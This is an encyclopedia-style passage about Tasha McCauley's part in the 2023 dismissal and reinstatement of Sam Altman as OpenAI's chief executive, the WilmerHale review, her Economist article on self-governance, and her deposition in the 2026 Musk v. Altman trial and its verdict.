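According to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026), Toner testified that one starting point for the dismissal was when Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a fellow director, confided his own concerns about Altman. Sutskever confirmed in court that he had then written the board a memo describing a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman. RTÉ reports that he spent about a year gathering evidence for the directors, whereas Bloomberg's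 *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he had only been thinking about his concerns for that long. A year of collecting evidence would make the dismissal look much more planned.

Toner gave a fuller account on a podcast in 2024, reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). She said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and had sometimes lied to it outright, but that the directors were slow to act because he always had an innocent-sounding explanation. In October 2023 she published a paper that was kinder to Anthropic's safety work than to that of its rival OpenAI. She alleged that Altman then lied to other directors to try to get her off the board, which was already seriously discussing his dismissal. If she has the order right, the quarrel over the paper added to an existing case against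 him. Her account also means that she was in a personal dispute with Altman when she voted.

The fourth vote came from Adam D'Angelo, and the dismissal would have failed if McCauley or any of the other three had refused. Toner, who did not single out McCauley's part, said that "all four of us who fired him" had concluded they could not believe what Altman told them.

In its announcement that day, OpenAI (2023) said Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work. It gave no examples. The directors also removed Greg Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay at the company. According to Fortune (2024), Brockman had not known of their plans, and he quit.

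### Altman's return and her resignation

Good Morning America reported that nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 800 employees signed a letter calling for the board to resign and for Altman to return. Microsoft announced it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department. Altman later wrote, in a message to staff published by OpenAI, that Microsoft's leaders had been "ready to welcome all of us". The employees could therefore credibly threaten to leave together.

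According to The Mendocino Voice, McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup". Her account is secondhand, so it is weak evidence of what either man said.

Sutskever then changed sides and signed a letter supporting Altman's return. He testified that the company would otherwise "have been destroyed" and called his decision "a Hail Mary", according to The Journal's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk*. The outside directors, McCauley, Toner and D'Angelo, still had three of the four remaining votes because Altman and Brockman were no longer on the board. They had the votes to refuse to take Altman back, but they might then have controlled a company with hardly any staff.

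OpenAI dates the decision to rehire Altman to 21 November. A day later, Fortune (2023) reported that D'Angelo was the only old director sure of a seat and that negotiations over McCauley, Toner and Sutskever were continuing. All three left, and the new board consisted of D'Angelo, the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers and, as chairman, Bret Taylor. McCauley had doubted Taylor's impartiality towards Altman.

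Some court reports say McCauley resigned, and others say she was ousted. Both descriptions are fair, because she gave up her seat as part of a settlement she had helped negotiate, while almost the whole staff was demanding that she go. Altman thanked her, Toner and D'Angelo "for working with us to come to this solution".

### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers formed a committee to oversee an outside review of the dismissal, and on 8 December 2023 the committee hired the law firm WilmerHale. The firm interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the findings and announced that Altman would rejoin the board.

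WilmerHale concluded that McCauley and her colleagues had accurately described their decision and their reasons in their public statement, and that they had acted within their broad discretion. It also found that they had expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems. Taylor told reporters that the review also found the board had "acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop (2024).

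WilmerHale was more critical of how the directors had carried out the dismissal. It found that they had acted in a hurry, without warning important partners, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer, and that they had not foreseen the turmoil at the company. The firm also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This means that another board could reasonably have kept him, which is a weaker finding than that the board was wrong to dismiss him.

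According to the summary, the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust between Altman and the board, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. This fits what Toner wrote in the weeks after the dismissal, that the issue was the board's ability to supervise the company and that she had no wish to slow its work (Fortune, 2023).

The summary does not address whether Altman had in fact misled the directors, which is the question that matters most for McCauley's account. WilmerHale confirmed that the board had stated its real reasons, but the board could still have been mistaken. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot check what evidence the firm found. Taylor and Summers had also joined the board in the settlement that brought Altman back, which is a reason for caution about their "full confidence" in him, but much less of a reason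 to doubt the findings in the old board's favour.

### The Economist article

McCauley and Toner published their article on 26 May 2024. They stood by Altman's dismissal on the ground that the board had a duty to "provide independent oversight and protect the company's public-interest mission", according to *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (Kachwala, 2024).

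They then argued that if any company could have governed itself while building advanced AI safely and ethically, it would have been OpenAI. A charity controlled it, and its investors had accepted limits on their returns.

They thought the test had failed. They accused Altman of working against the board's oversight and fostering a "toxic culture of lying", according to The Decoder. They also thought events since their departure were a bad sign, pointing to Altman's return to the board and the loss of senior safety staff. They concluded that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and that governments would therefore have to regulate AI companies.

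The events of November 2023 support this argument. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it, but within days employees and Microsoft had made the decision unworkable. Many employees had shares in a company whose value was rising fast, so they had a profit motive, as outside investors did. But they may also have signed the letter out of loyalty to Altman, or because the board had told them almost nothing about its reasons.

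One weakness in McCauley's account is that OpenAI's board was a poor example of such boards. It had left three seats empty, relied on the chief executive for information and, as WilmerHale found, handled the dismissal badly. A stronger board might have done better, although it would have faced the same threat of staff leaving en masse.

Altman's alleged lying is also harder to blame on profit than his reinstatement is, because a chief executive can mislead the board of a charity that has no investors. McCauley and Toner's case explains more convincingly why the board could not make the dismissal last than why it had to dismiss him.

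A regulator would depend on companies for much of its information, as the board did. But employees could not remove a regulator by threatening to resign, which is an advantage over a board of directors.

Later departures fit the article's warning about safety staff. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team working on how to control highly capable AI, left the same month and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, told the jury in 2026 that OpenAI had dissolved her team at the end of 2024. She had also worried that the directors who replaced McCauley and Toner lacked their safety experience.

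### The reply from Taylor and Summers

Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist on 30 May. They cited WilmerHale's finding that the dismissal had not come from concerns about the pace of development or OpenAI's statements to investors, customers and partners. They wrote that in six months of nearly daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues". They agreed that AI needs effective regulation and said OpenAI was already talking to governments about it.

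The first point does not contradict McCauley and Toner's account of the dismissal, because they complained about honesty and oversight, and WilmerHale had found a loss of trust. But it does make the dismissal a poor example of directors stepping in to stop a dangerous product.

The second point is relevant to whether Altman was a suitable chief executive in 2024, but it is weak evidence of how he behaved earlier. Taylor and Summers were describing how he treated them after the previous board had dismissed him, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, so he had a strong reason to be more open with the new board.

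Two days before the reply, OpenAI had announced a safety and security committee led by its own directors, as it began training its next model. Such a committee could be useful, but it is another form of self-governance, so it does not meet McCauley and Toner's main objection.

### Her deposition in Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk's lawyers played parts of McCauley's video deposition in Oakland on 7 May 2026, using the old board's distrust of Altman to attack his credibility. The Mendocino Voice wrote that McCauley seemed nervous and was at times halting.

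McCauley testified that the structure that had made her "cautiously optimistic" in 2018 could work only if the company's leaders kept the board informed. She sorted the board's later worries into three "buckets": Altman's resistance to oversight, his lies, and the concerns that senior leaders were raising about him. She also said his behaviour had led to "repeated crisis events".

These worries led her to doubt whether the charity's board still had meaningful oversight of the company, and the doubts were growing at a time when she expected the stakes for AI safety to get "a lot higher". Safety therefore mattered to her reasoning, though indirectly. She worried that the board would be unable to find out if a product were dangerous, even if she did not think any particular product was. WilmerHale's finding about safety is compatible with this.

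Press reports differ on McCauley's most quoted remark. In *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*, Atkins (2026) attributes the phrase "toxic culture of lying" to a former director who had voted to dismiss Altman. According to Futurism, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo attributed it to McCauley when he questioned Altman. The Mendocino Voice reported her as saying that the board was hearing about a "toxic culture" in which other people were "copying" the dishonesty. If that version is right, she was relaying what people at OpenAI had told the directors rather than what she had seen herself.

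Schizer, the nonprofit expert hired by Musk's side, testified the same day about how a board should respond to such problems. He said it was unacceptable for a chief executive to deny the board complete and reliable information. Molo also asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer replied that a board could not accept this even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion supports the dismissal only if the facts were as Molo described them.

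### Other witnesses and Altman's answer

Toner, whose testimony was similar to McCauley's, attributed the dismissal to a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board, not to a single cause. Their agreement is only weak corroboration, since the two had served on the board together and had already published a joint account.

Mira Murati, who was OpenAI's chief technology officer and briefly replaced Altman, is a more useful witness because she worked with him every day. She testified that he would tell one person one thing and "completely the opposite to another person", and that he was at times deceptive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. She also agreed that he had undermined her and, as Sutskever had complained in his memo, set executives against one another. Murati and Sutskever were both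 senior leaders of the kind McCauley had in mind in her third group of concerns.

The former director Shivon Zilis supported part of the complaint about oversight. She said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without any communication with directors, according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she was not a neutral source, but Toner, who had no such ties, gave a similar account.

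The witnesses most strongly support McCauley's claim that senior colleagues distrusted Altman. Their accounts are not fully independent, because the directors relied partly on what Sutskever and other executives told them. McCauley's account and Sutskever's memo therefore do not count as two separate observations of the same lies.

Altman testified on 12 May. He called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and said he had not heard McCauley's testimony. According to KEYT, he attributed the conflict to "misunderstandings", criticised how the board had handled his removal and said "I was not trying to deceive the board". When Molo asked whether he always told the truth, Altman answered that there had surely been times in his life when he had not, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026).

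Altman's answer is consistent with the directors having been sincerely mistaken. It mainly concerns his intentions, whereas McCauley complained that the board could not rely on what he said, which can be true even if a chief executive never means to deceive the board. But she also spoke of lies, and on that point the two accounts directly conflict.

### The verdict

In closing arguments, Molo returned to the point that even OpenAI's board had not trusted Altman, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy argued that there was no evidence Musk had attached any restrictions to his donations.

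The jury sided with OpenAI on 18 May 2026 after deliberating for about two hours, unanimously finding that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue and filed in 2024. The nine jurors did not rule on the merits, Fortune (2026) reported. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to DW.

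The verdict therefore did not settle whether McCauley's account is true. The events she described mostly took place in 2022 and 2023, too recently to show that Musk had missed the deadline to sue. Even a ruling on the merits might have left that question open, because the court could have decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose without deciding whether Altman had lied to his directors.

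McCauley has made no known public statement about the trial or its outcome.
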